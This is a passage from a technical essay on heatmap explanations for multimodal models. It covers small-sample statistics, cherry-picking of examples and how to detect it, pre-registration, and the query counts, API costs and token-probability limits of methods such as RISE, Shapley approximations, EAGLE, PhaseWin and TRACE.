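The usual margin of error, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, doesn't work for six successes out of six. It uses the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of trials. When p is 100%, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results to see how much the average varies, gives the same interval because every resample contains six successes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against both approaches for small evaluations of language models and recommends Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods better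 suited to small samples. A Bayesian who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would conclude from six successes that the failure rate is below 35% with 95% probability, which is close to the 39% above.

All of this assumes that the researcher drew the images at random from the kind of images the claim is about. A random sample of animal photographs can't support a claim about charts or scanned forms, whether it contains six images or 300.

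### Six good pictures out of twenty

Most published examples are not chosen at random. Suppose a method works on 30% of images, and a researcher tries it on twenty and prints the six best maps. The chance that at least six of the twenty maps are good is 58%, and with forty images it rises to 99%.

Selecting which examples to show greatly weakens the evidence that a method works on 90% of images rather than 30%. With six random images, the better method succeeds on all six 53% of the time and the worse one 0.07% of the time, so six successes favour the better method by a factor of 729. If the researcher instead picks six good maps from twenty tries, the better method almost always supplies them and the worse one does so 58% of the time. The factor falls to 1.7, even though readers see six good maps in both cases.

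Leavitt and Morcos point out that visual inspection can lead to cherry-picking "intentionally or unintentionally". A researcher who discards a confusing map because the photograph was "not a clear example" may sincerely believe it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known case of a related problem in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that apparently responded to the emotions shown. The standard analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Showing a gallery of the best maps without reporting how many the researcher looked at is the same error.

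### Comparing two methods

Papers on new methods often print a row of heatmaps for each of several methods, and the new method's maps look tidiest. A small set of images can reveal a very large difference between methods if the images are chosen at random and the judges don't know which method made each map. For example, if two methods were equally good, the chance that either one would win on all six of six images is 1 in 32.

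Realistic differences are usually smaller. Say one method works on 60% of images and another on 67%. The number of images needed for each method is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.60 · 0.40 + 0.67 · 0.33] / (0.67 − 0.60)² ≈ 740

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many images.

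This formula assumes that each method is tested on a separate set of images. Testing both on the same images usually takes fewer, since an image on which both succeed or both fail doesn't help show which method is better. Suppose both methods succeed on 56% of images, only the better one succeeds on 11%, and only the worse one succeeds on 4%. Their success rates are still 67% and 60%, but about 230 images are now enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for this paired design, intended to help people who build language model tests decide how many questions to write.

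The sample size for a paired comparison is easy to get wrong. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) works through a comparison that needs about 1,028 test items. Someone using a common reference or tool (Cohen's textbook, G\*Power or a package for R) will get about half that number if they apply the correction for pairing to a result meant for a single group. The tools' own outputs are defensible.

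### Claims that no picture could refute

A large random sample doesn't help if no result would count against the claim. Leavitt and Morcos consider this the main obstacle in interpretability research. In their view, researchers too often use pictures to build an intuition without turning it into a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove. They also cite one experiment in which heatmaps did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about images, and another in which heatmaps helped only weakly with predicting a classifier's output.

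They illustrate the remedy by improving a vague hypothesis about neurons in steps, and the same steps work for a claim about heatmaps. "The background is fundamental to how the model sees wolves" isn't testable because "fundamental" is undefined. "If the background matters, some heatmaps will highlight it" could in principle be false, but a patient researcher will nearly always find such a heatmap. "If the model relies on snow, replacing the snow with grass will make it answer 'wolf' less often" is much better because it predicts the result of an experiment. The best version also tests a rival hypothesis, that the model relies on the animal. Changing the snow should affect the answer more than replacing the wolf with a husky if the model relies on snow, and less if it relies on the animal.

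Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, measured how often researchers take these later steps. They looked at heatmaps of agents that learn to play Atari video games by trial and error. From 90 papers, they found 11 that used heatmaps to support a total of 46 claims about an agent's behaviour. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues couldn't see how to test this. The claim that GPT-Vision didn't understand speed is hard to test for much the same reason.

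They then tested three claims, using versions of the games in which they could set the position of every object. Blurring or greying out part of a screen produces an image the game would never show. Moving an object within the game avoids this.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular explanation of how trained agents play is that they learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and heatmaps highlight the tunnel. If agents do this, the highlight should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. They also moved the ball and paddle left along with the bricks, in case the agent was responding to their relative positions, but this didn't restore the original pattern. The highlight depended at least partly on the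 tunnel's position on the screen.

This result alone doesn't show whether the heatmap or the popular story is wrong. The agent may never have learned a general idea of a tunnel, in which case the heatmap could be accurate.

The second test is more informative about the heatmaps. In Amidar, a game in which the player fills in a maze while avoiding enemies, heatmaps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues tested the agent with the score reset to zero at intervals, replaced with random numbers, frozen, or counting down from 3,000. They averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 time steps for each version. The agent earned less reward under every change, though by different amounts, while the highlight on the score stayed close to its original pattern. Changes in the highlight correlated only weakly with changes in reward, with coefficients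 between 0.04 and 0.27. The heatmaps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but they gave almost no indication of when changing it would do harm.

The third claim was that the agent pays more attention to enemies as they get closer, which is how it looked to people watching the heatmaps. Over 1,000 frames, there was no consistent relationship between distance and attention across the five enemies. Two of the correlations were statistically significant, but they had opposite signs. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were all within 0.07 of zero.

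These results come from two simple games with agents trained in one way, so they don't show how often heatmaps of photographs mislead. Memorising positions helps an agent that always sees the same board more than it helps a model trained on millions of varied images. But the same procedure can be used on photographs, by stating what a heatmap implies about an altered image and then making that image. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are useful for exploring but should not serve as explanations on their own.

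In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about newer methods. They want claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, so that people could use them to evaluate the model. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. Attention maps, which show the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, fail all three.

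One of their examples explains why extra pictures of the same kind may not help. A model translating an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish has to choose a grammatical gender. In a toy dataset where every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that drives the choice of "el" could represent "doctor" or "male". Every sentence in that dataset fits both readings, but a sentence about a female doctor would distinguish them. Likewise, a few photographs of wolves on grass might reveal whether a model uses the wolf or the snow, which even a thousand photographs of wolves in snow can't do.

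Lee and colleagues rate only methods that use a model's internals, so their comparison doesn't include black-box heatmaps. Heatmaps made by hiding regions should do fairly well on falsifiability, because if a region mattered, changing it should change the answer. But the method already hid the region to make the map, so a real test needs a different change, such as moving the object or replacing it with another.

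### Can a reader tell that the examples were selected?

Research on other kinds of explanation suggests that even a sceptical reader would find it very hard to detect selection from the published examples alone.

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service that explains its own decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for the colour of their skin and then blames their shoes. Someone who hears one such excuse can't refute it, because there is always a fair rule that would reject that person. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore skin colour would do so. To expose the bouncer, people have to find two visitors who differ only in skin colour and get different treatment.

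Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how many queries that would take for a small neural network that rated 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status as four features that a dishonest bank might want to hide. Swapping all four between real customers changed the decision 4.25% of the time, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. They calculate that 99% confidence would take 160 pairs of queries when all four are swapped and 2,555 when only sex and marital status are. The formula for a run without failures gives somewhat lower numbers, about 110 and 1,700, but a few queries would still be far from enough.

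*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of cherry-picking itself. A counterfactual explanation states what change would have led a model to a different decision, for example "with €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Many such statements can be true of one person. The same applicant might also have got the loan if she were male, and a lender that preferred to hide this could give only the explanation about income.

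By their definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if the provider's actual criterion doesn't rank it first among all the explanations the provider could have produced with the models and search methods under consideration. The definition is clear, but an auditor can't apply it directly, because the auditor knows only the models, methods and criterion that the provider chooses to disclose. A provider can look at the results first and then announce a respectable criterion that ranks its preferred explanation first.

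Hinns and colleagues tried this on Adult, a standard dataset of personal records. The imaginary provider ran a search program with ten random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), which gave ten candidate explanations per person. The provider secretly avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status. When he claimed to choose the candidate closest to the person's actual data, the auditor could rerun the code and see that this was false. When he claimed to choose the one that changed the fewest features, the auditor checked the first ten people and found nothing wrong. There were 8 discrepancies in the first 100. Many candidates changed the same number of features, so the provider could usually find an acceptable one among those tied for first.

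A small audit can easily miss discrepant cases. If 8% of cases are discrepant, a random sample of ten will include none of them 43% of the time. A sample of 36 is needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Quality scores were no more reliable as a warning sign. Hinns and colleagues compared an unrestricted search with one that couldn't change the sensitive features, varying the seed for the model or for the search. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted search scored better because it changed fewer features on average, so an auditor who expected selective explanations to look worse would have been misled. This can happen by luck, since the search program stops at the first explanation that works and the restriction can steer it away from poor ones.

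They also prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if the auditor knows nothing about which models, methods or ranking criterion the provider might have used. Any explanation could then have come from some combination of these, and to clear the provider, the auditor would have to show that no conceivable alternative ranked higher. These assumptions are extreme, and the result weakens as soon as the provider commits to anything. If a bank claims to use a linear model, for instance, an auditor may be able to show that no linear model could have produced its explanations. Hinns and colleagues also note that computers store numbers with finite precision, so the alternatives are usually finite, though far too many to check. An auditor can therefore prove cherry-picking by finding one higher-ranked alternative, but ruling it out is generally infeasible.

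### Do these results apply to images?

Both experiments used tables of personal data with a modest number of columns, and neither involved heatmaps or a model that writes text. The figures (8 in 100 and 25 in 100) depend on one dataset and one search program, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for images. The imaginary lender also wants to hide a sensitive feature, while a researcher with a new method mostly wants readable pictures.

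The arithmetic of small audits also applies to images, since it doesn't depend on the kind of data. The problem of undisclosed choices applies too, and is probably worse. For a heatmap, a researcher chooses the photograph, the prompt, the target score, the size of the regions, the filler, the colour scale and often a random seed. With text-only access, the researcher may also choose a reference text and a surrogate model. A paper that prints six maps without stating how they were chosen rules out almost no way of choosing them, so the reader's situation is close to the one assumed in the undetectability proof. One difference is that the reader usually knows which model the maps describe, though for a closed model that means knowing its name and perhaps being able to query it.

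RISE's masks and the noise in gradient estimates both depend on random seeds, so a researcher can rerun these methods and keep the best map. Suppose a method gives a convincing map on 30% of runs, independently each time. A researcher draws six images at random, but makes five maps of each and keeps the best. The chance of at least one convincing map for a given image is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%, and the chance of getting one for all six images is 33%. With one run per image, it would have been 0.07%. Methods without randomness, such as occlusion with a fixed square or exact Shapley values for a few regions, prevent this kind of selection if the model's own outputs are stable, although the other choices remain.

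Unlike the auditor in these studies, readers of image papers don't need to prove that anyone selected the examples. If the code, prompts and settings are public and the model is still in service, they can run the method on new random images and measure its success rate directly. This is no longer possible for GPT-Vision, which is out of service.

### Fixing the choice in advance

Detecting selection afterwards is unreliable, so Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the choices beforehand. They suggest either declaring the random seeds in advance or using a fixed procedure that averages over several seeds. They also recommend disclosing all settings and the computing budget, with the budget given as a number of evaluations because the same time limit allows more evaluations on faster hardware.

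For a study of a closed multimodal model, this means writing down the image collection, the number of images, the random draw, the prompt, the model version, the target score and the number of runs per image before making any maps. It also means writing down the criterion for success, because otherwise the researcher can decide what counts as a good map after seeing it. Psychology and other social sciences adopted pre-registration, a public record of the plan made before the study, after many of their published findings turned out to be false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the reforms that interpretability researchers could learn from.

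A researcher can get around pre-registration by trying many random draws in private and registering the one that came out best. One way to prevent this is to let someone else pick the seed, or to take it from a public lottery drawn after the registration date. Practicing privately on other images is then harmless and may well improve the method.

The next step is to publish every output. Three hundred heatmaps with their prompts and replies fit easily in an online appendix, where readers can count for themselves or apply a stricter criterion. Sharing only the code is a weaker safeguard because, as Hinns and colleagues stress, rerunning it shows that the procedure could have produced a published example, but not that the researcher published everything the procedure produced.

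Researchers can still choose a few attractive pictures for the main text if they also report the failures. Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies for interest, said so, and tried to run the confirming experiments only after choosing. Researchers whose method works on six of twenty random images can print all six, as long as they report that they tested twenty. The reader then knows that the success rate is probably between 12% and 54%, and printing a few of the fourteen failures would show what tends to go wrong.

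## How many queries does an explanation need?

The number of queries an explanation needs depends mostly on how the regions of an image interact. Suppose a researcher splits an image into 64 regions. If each region added a fixed amount to the target score no matter what else was visible, 65 queries would be enough, one for the full image and one with each region hidden. If every combination of regions could have its own unpredictable effect, the researcher would have to test all 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 quintillion. Real models fall in between, and practical methods reduce the number of queries by making assumptions about the interactions.

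### Averages over random masks

RISE needs far more than 65 queries even when the regions' contributions are additive. Suppose each of n regions adds 1/n to the score, and each mask hides each region independently with probability one half. The mean score is then 1/n higher when a given region is visible than when it is hidden. The other regions also vary from mask to mask, so after N masks the measured difference has a random error of about 1/√(nN). The ratio of signal to error is √(N/n), so the number of masks must grow in proportion to the number of regions to keep the same ratio. With 64 regions, 500 masks give a ratio of 2.8 and 8,000 masks give 11.

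The ImageNet tests of the gradient estimator used 8,000 masks per image for RISE. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, used 5,000.

Random masks don't depend on which answer the caller wants to explain, so a caller who stores all the probabilities from each run can reuse the same queries to explain any number of words or labels. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) does this with sampled Shapley values for multiple-choice questions about videos, where the players are video frames and words. Each run gives a score for every answer option, so explaining all the options takes no more queries than explaining one.

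### Shapley values without 2ⁿ queries

Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for every subset of regions, so each extra region doubles the number of queries. Twelve regions take 4,096 queries and 25 take 33.5 million. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) stops exhaustive evaluation at 25.

The simplest approximation averages each region's contribution over random orders. For each order, the caller starts from an empty image, adds the regions one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. With 64 regions, each order takes 63 new queries, because all orders share the empty and the full image. A hundred orders therefore take about 6,300. If a region's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over 100 orders leaves an error of about 0.01. That is too large, because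 64 regions sharing a score of 1.0 have an average Shapley value of only 0.016. Cutting the error to 0.004 would take 625 orders, or about 39,000 queries.

Regression makes better use of each query. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version of LIME with Shapley weights, fits all the Shapley values in a single regression, so every masked image helps to estimate every value. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes this regression for a game whose players are question tokens and visual tokens. It also discusses FastSHAP, which trains a separate network to output the values directly. Most of the computation then happens during training, so FastSHAP is worthwhile only for someone who wants to explain many images.

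Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, train a small two-layer network for each image instead. They cut the image into 12 × 12 = 144 patches, hide random subsets of them 1,000 times, and record the probability that the multimodal model gives to its original answer. The small network learns to predict that probability from which patches are visible. They then estimate the Shapley values by sampling this network, which takes no further queries to the multimodal model.

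One explanation still took about 150 seconds for the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B on four graphics cards. Zhu and colleagues tested the maps on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Erasing the 10% of pixels ranked highest in the map sharply lowered the probability of the answer, while erasing the 90% ranked lowest hardly changed it.

These are the Shapley values of the small network, so the heatmap is wrong wherever that network fits the real model badly. The network also can't have learned much about particular combinations of patches from 1,000 examples, since 144 patches form 10,296 pairs.

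ProxySHAP, Thies and colleagues' method, corrects for this problem. It fits a set of decision trees to the sampled masks and scores, then computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, which takes no further queries. It then uses the same samples to estimate the Shapley values of the differences between the model's real scores and the trees' predictions, and adds these estimates to the trees' values. With enough samples, the result approaches the model's own Shapley values even if the trees fit poorly.

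The method also estimates interactions, which single scores can't show. In the fetch example, the interaction between the dog and the ball is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.3, the part of the score that appears only when both are visible. Estimating interactions takes many queries because there are so many of them. For example, 64 regions have 2,016 pairs. The correction also gets noisier, as the bound on its variance grows in proportion to the number of regions for pairs and to the square of that number for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players (here, regions), unless the query budget is very large.

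The ProxySHAP paper includes one explanation of SigLIP-2 that took 2,048 calls. It also reports tests on CLIP, using 200 captioned photographs with about 60 to 72 players each and budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 calls. ProxySHAP did better on insertion and deletion than the earlier regression method, and the correction didn't help. This is encouraging for budgets of a few thousand queries, but CLIP and SigLIP-2 only score how well a caption fits an image and don't write answers.

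### Greedy search and EAGLE

Search methods look for a short list of regions that restores the model's answer. They test only the combinations that come up during the search, instead of averaging over all of them.

EAGLE, by Chen and colleagues, first divides the image into superpixels, 64 in its finest setting. It then gives any set of regions S a score with two terms:

F(S) = Σ p(token | only S visible) + Σ [1 − p(token | S hidden)]

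The sums run over the words to explain. The first term measures sufficiency, or whether S is enough to produce the words. The second measures necessity, or whether the words become unlikely without S. For the dog alone, the score is 0.6 + (1 − 0.1) = 1.5. For the ball alone, it is 0.1 + (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. (Halving these gives the Shapley values of 0.75 and 0.25, but in general that works only with two regions.)

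Greedy selection tries each region on its own and keeps the one with the highest score. It then tries each remaining region together with those already chosen, keeps the best, and repeats until every region has a rank. With 64 regions, this means testing 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 sets. Each set needs two runs of the model, one with only that set visible and one with it hidden, so the total is 4,160 queries. Chen and colleagues give the formula for the number of sets as the number of inferences, which counts only one run per set.

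That agrees well with later measurements. In the paper that introduced the search methods CoPAIR and TRACE, Gu and colleagues counted between 4,092 and 4,255 queries per image for greedy search on two open multimodal models. The count can exceed 4,160, probably because the segmentation program aims for 64 regions but sometimes produces more.

The necessity term doubles the number of queries. On captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Chen and colleagues got an insertion score of 0.698 with sufficiency alone and 0.701 with both terms. The deletion score improved more, from 0.525 to 0.460. Someone who only wants to know which regions are enough for the answer could reasonably drop the necessity term.

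The same search also indicates how much each word depends on the image. EAGLE tracks each word's probability as it adds the ranked regions back to the image. If the probability barely changes, the word probably comes from the prompt and the preceding text, as "of" might after "a slice".

EAGLE's colours can misrepresent how much each region contributed. The first region gets a score of 0, and each later region gets the previous score minus the size of its own gain. Suppose three regions raise F by 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Their scores are 0, −0.9 and −1.0, which become 1, 0.1 and 0 after rescaling. The second region contributed almost as much as the first but is nearly as pale as the third. Insertion and deletion scores use only the ranking, so they wouldn't reveal this.

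If adding regions never lowers the score, and each region's gain can only shrink as the set grows (a property called submodularity), greedy search is guaranteed to find a set that scores at least 63% of the best possible for its size. Gu and colleagues prove that a two-term score like this one can't be submodular, except in the trivial case where all contributions add up.

The reason fits in a few lines. Write G for the target score and V for the full set of regions. Adding region i to an empty set raises F by

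G(i) − G(nothing) + G(V) − G(V without i)

Adding an element to the set last raises F by exactly as much as adding it first. If F is submodular, that gain can never grow as the set does, so it must be constant throughout. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not be strictly submodular, and they cite a weaker guarantee that depends on how far the score departs from submodularity. The case for greedy search therefore rests mainly on its measured results.

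### Re-scoring fewer regions

Greedy search uses most of its queries on regions that are unlikely to be picked next. For example, it retests a patch of empty sky in every later round, even if that patch added nothing in the first.

PhaseWin works in phases to avoid this. Each phase begins by testing every remaining region once and accepting the best. That region's gain sets two thresholds. Regions above the higher threshold go into a pool of candidates, regions below the lower one drop out, and the rest wait for the next phase. PhaseWin sorts the pool by the gains it has already measured and re-tests only some of the regions near the top. Once a re-tested gain falls too far below the reference, the next phase begins.

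To make the first ten picks out of 64, greedy search tests 64 + 63 + … + 55 = 595 sets. PhaseWin would test 64 + 9 = 73 if all ten came from one phase and each pick after the first needed a single re-test. In practice it saves less, because phases end early and some picks need several re-tests. On the multimodal models, Gu and colleagues counted 1,543 to 2,239 queries per image, between about a third and just over half of greedy search's total.

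Gu and colleagues describe PhaseWin's query count as linear in the number of regions. Their proof assumes that the picture contains a fixed number of meaningful blocks of evidence, however finely one divides it. The two papers' results for CLIP's ResNet-101 version, where they aimed for 50 and 64 regions, allow a rough check. Greedy search's query count, which grows with the square of the number of regions, rose from 1,737 to about 4,080, a factor of 2.35. A linear method's count should therefore have risen by a factor of about √2.35 ≈ 1.5, but PhaseWin's rose from 951 to about 1,790, a factor of 1.9. The settings may have differed between the papers, but this is weak support for extending the linear rule to hundreds of regions.

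More queries do not guarantee a better map. On a larger version of CLIP with 50 regions, PhaseWin reached an insertion score of 0.799 with 872 queries and greedy search reached 0.824 with 1,736, while RISE reached only 0.636 with 5,000. However, the comparison favours greedy search and PhaseWin because they directly optimise something very close to the insertion and deletion scores. Hua Zhang co-wrote the papers on EAGLE, PhaseWin and TRACE, so these comparisons aren't independent. How much PhaseWin's shortcut lowers the insertion score also depends on the model. With 64 regions, its score was less than 1% below greedy search's on POPE with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but 15% below on CLIP's ResNet-101 version.

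### One mask instead of a ranking

Many users don't need a rank for all 64 regions. They want to know which handful of regions the answer rests on.

TRACE searches directly for a set of fixed size, ten regions in the multimodal experiments. There are about 150 billion such sets. TRACE draws 32 of them at random, shows the model only the chosen regions each time, and records the probability of the target answer. It keeps the best seven sets, makes their regions more likely to be drawn, and draws another 32. After five rounds it returns the best set it has seen. This takes 160 queries by design, and Gu and colleagues report about 165. The count is low partly because TRACE uses only sufficiency, and adding the necessity term would double it.

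Whether 160 tries are enough depends on how scattered the evidence is. If one set in 200 came within 80% of the best, random draws would include such a set 55% of the time. Gu and colleagues estimate 88% if each round multiplies the odds of drawing one by 1.5. Under similar assumptions, with the important blocks making up 5% of the draws at the start, they estimate 75% when the answer needs evidence from two separate blocks and about 10% when it needs three. These figures rest on assumed inputs, but they suggest that TRACE would struggle with a question that requires comparing several parts of a chart.

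CoPAIR merges 64 regions into 16 groups of neighbouring regions, tests each group alone, and then tests all pairs among the best 14, which takes 16 + 91 = 107 queries. Ranking eight small regions inside the winning pair would take another 36, for a total of 143. Gu and colleagues report 142 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

A full search can also start from either method's result, but this saves few queries. On POPE with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, starting from TRACE's set reduced greedy search from 4,148 queries to 3,984 and slightly improved the insertion score. Skipping the ranking of the remaining regions saves far more.

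TRACE's most striking result is in correcting hallucinations, meaning wrong answers about whether an object is in the picture. Gu and colleagues took questions from RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, that the models had answered wrongly. For each question, TRACE looked for ten regions that made the correct answer likely, and the model answered again from those regions. A single TRACE mask of these regions corrected 255 of 270 answers (94.44%) for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 (96.00%) for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 84.44% and 82.67% for CoPAIR. Greedy search corrected over 99% for both models, but its full ranking gave it many masks to try per image, and it took about 25 times as many queries as TRACE.

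The repair rates are good evidence that TRACE finds inputs that change the answer, but weaker evidence about why the model was wrong. When a model wrongly reports a snowboard, for example, hiding 84% of the picture is an easy way to get a "no". Random masks of ten regions would be a useful comparison. The search also requires the correct answer in advance, so it can't repair an answer that nobody has checked.

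A mask that works also need not be the only one. In a test on 100 images with CLIP, Gu and colleagues compared TRACE's set of four regions with the top four from its set of six. On average, the two shared only 43% of their regions. A user can therefore conclude from one such mask that its regions are enough, but not that the model used only those regions.

### Coarser regions

The easiest way to use fewer queries is to cut the image into fewer pieces. Chen and colleagues tried three settings for EAGLE on captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The query counts below follow from the formula.

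| Regions | Greedy queries | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1,332 | 0.687 | 0.459 |
| 50 | 2,550 | 0.690 | 0.451 |
| 64 | 4,160 | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Using 36 regions instead of 64 cuts the number of queries by 68% and lowers the insertion score by 2%, without worsening the deletion score. For captions of everyday photographs, this looks like a good tradeoff.

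An average over such captions can hide errors on small details. If an image of 448 × 448 pixels is divided into 64 equal regions, each covers about 56 × 56 pixels. With 36 regions, each covers about 75 × 75. A heatmap can't separate two things inside the same region. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model InternVL3.5 failed to detect a spoon partly covered by a fork, and removing the fork's head corrected the answer. A region that contained both the fork's head and the spoon could not have shown this. Small details such as a digit on a price tag or a label on a chart's axis present the same problem.

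Finer regions can also mislead a search. If a boundary between regions splits a dog's face, neither half may raise the score much alone, so a greedy search may skip both. CoPAIR uses groups for this reason. A sensible compromise is to search coarse regions first and split only those that matter, although this can miss a small detail in a region that seemed unimportant.

### The bill

On a commercial interface, the cost of an explanation is

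queries × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Prices differ between models and change often, so this example uses round numbers. If the image and prompt come to 1,000 input tokens at $2 per million, and the answer to 10 output tokens at $10 per million, one query costs $0.0021. In the table, "rounds" is the number of times the caller has to wait for results before choosing the next masks.

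| Method | Queries | Rounds | One image | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 64 regions | 65 | 1 | $0.14 | $137 |
| TRACE, one mask | 165 | about 5 | $0.35 | $347 |
| Patchwise Shapley values | 1,000 | 1 | $2.10 | $2,100 |
| PhaseWin | 2,000 | varies | $4.20 | $4,200 |
| Greedy search, 64 regions | 4,160 | 64 | $8.74 | $8,736 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 1 | $16.80 | $16,800 |

A few dollars is affordable for a single disputed answer, but the cost adds up in evaluations. Comparing greedy search with RISE on 230 images, as in the earlier paired-comparison example, would cost about $5,900. Exact Shapley values for 25 regions would cost about $70,000 for one image.

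Scoring a map with insertion and deletion curves over 64 regions takes up to about 130 more queries per image, which Gu and colleagues do not include in their counts. This adds little to RISE's total but nearly doubles TRACE's. Scoring a single mask takes only two checks, one with the mask's regions alone and one with everything else.

Input tokens make up 95% of the price, and covering part of an image in grey doesn't reduce their number. Shrinking the image would, but the model might then give a different answer, and the map would explain that answer instead of the original. Output tokens make up a larger share of the price if the model writes out its reasoning first and the service charges for it. With 500 tokens of reasoning, the cost per query rises from $0.0021 to $0.0071, and greedy search on 1,000 images costs about $29,500.

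Rate limits can matter as much as money. At 500 requests a minute, greedy search takes over eight minutes per image and almost six days for 1,000 images, while TRACE takes five and a half hours for all 1,000. If the service also caps input at 200,000 tokens a minute, it accepts only 200 of these requests a minute, and greedy search takes two weeks for the 1,000 images.

Even without a cap, the number of rounds sets a minimum delay. If each reply takes two seconds, greedy search's 64 rounds take at least two minutes, while RISE can send all its masks at once. RISE is also a better fit for discounted overnight processing, where a service offers it, because greedy search would need 64 nights per batch of images.

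All these figures apply when one request returns the probability of the chosen answer. A caller who has to estimate it from 20 repeated replies needs about 20 times as many requests.

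## What can be measured when the model returns only text?

Most of the methods above need the probability of a chosen answer, which some leading commercial models don't return. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither token probabilities nor a custom temperature (which controls how random the replies are). For the rest of the GPT-6 family, access to probabilities depends on reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before answering. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to request probabilities only when the effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, doesn't mention probabilities.

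Developers who tested older models found that support for token probabilities varies from model to model. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer got up to five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token they wrote, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. In the thread *Get logprobs at output token level* on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected requests for probabilities as unsupported. It is therefore worth sending a test request before planning a study.

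Even when an API returns probabilities, a caller may still be unable to score a fixed answer. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns the probability of each token in the model's reply, but not of text the caller supplies. EAGLE therefore can't explain a whole caption, because it has to keep the original words fixed while it masks the image. RISE, TRACE and PhaseWin can still explain a one-token answer as long as that token stays among the alternatives the API reports.

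If masking pushes the answer off the list of most likely tokens, the caller learns only an upper bound on its probability. When the service lists the 20 most likely tokens, any other token has a probability of at most 1/21, or about 5%, because each listed token is at least as likely. The bound is 17% with five listed tokens and 50% with one. For most heatmaps, it is enough to know that an answer fell from 90% to below 5%, but not that it fell to somewhere below 50%.

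Turning reasoning off to get probabilities also changes what the heatmap explains. If a model normally works through a chart step by step, a heatmap made with reasoning effort set to "none" shows which regions mattered to the answer it gave without reasoning. The answer it reaches by reasoning may depend on different regions.

### Counting repeated answers

A caller who sees only text can estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question k times and counting. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/k), as for any success rate. With 20 replies and a true probability p of 0.9, this is about 0.07, so a region whose removal lowers the probability to 0.8 would be hard to tell from noise. The sample-size formula for comparing two methods also works for comparing two versions of an image. With the same 5% significance level and 80% power, it gives these figures:

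| Fall in the answer's probability | Replies needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 17 |
| 90% to 70% | 59 |
| 90% to 80% | 196 |
| 90% to 88% | about 3,800 |

Occlusion with 64 regions uses 65 versions of the image, the original plus one for each hidden region. Detecting falls from 90% to 70% takes 59 replies per version, or 3,835 in total, instead of 65. Even then, about three regions would pass the 5% test by chance if none of them mattered. Dividing the significance level by 64 corrects for this but raises the number of replies per version to about 132.

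Greedy search works badly with this noise because it always picks the region with the highest score. Suppose 64 regions are equally useless, the model gives the answer half the time whichever region is visible, and the caller collects 20 replies for each. Each score then has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the highest of the 64 will on average be about 26 points too high. The search then builds its next round on that region.

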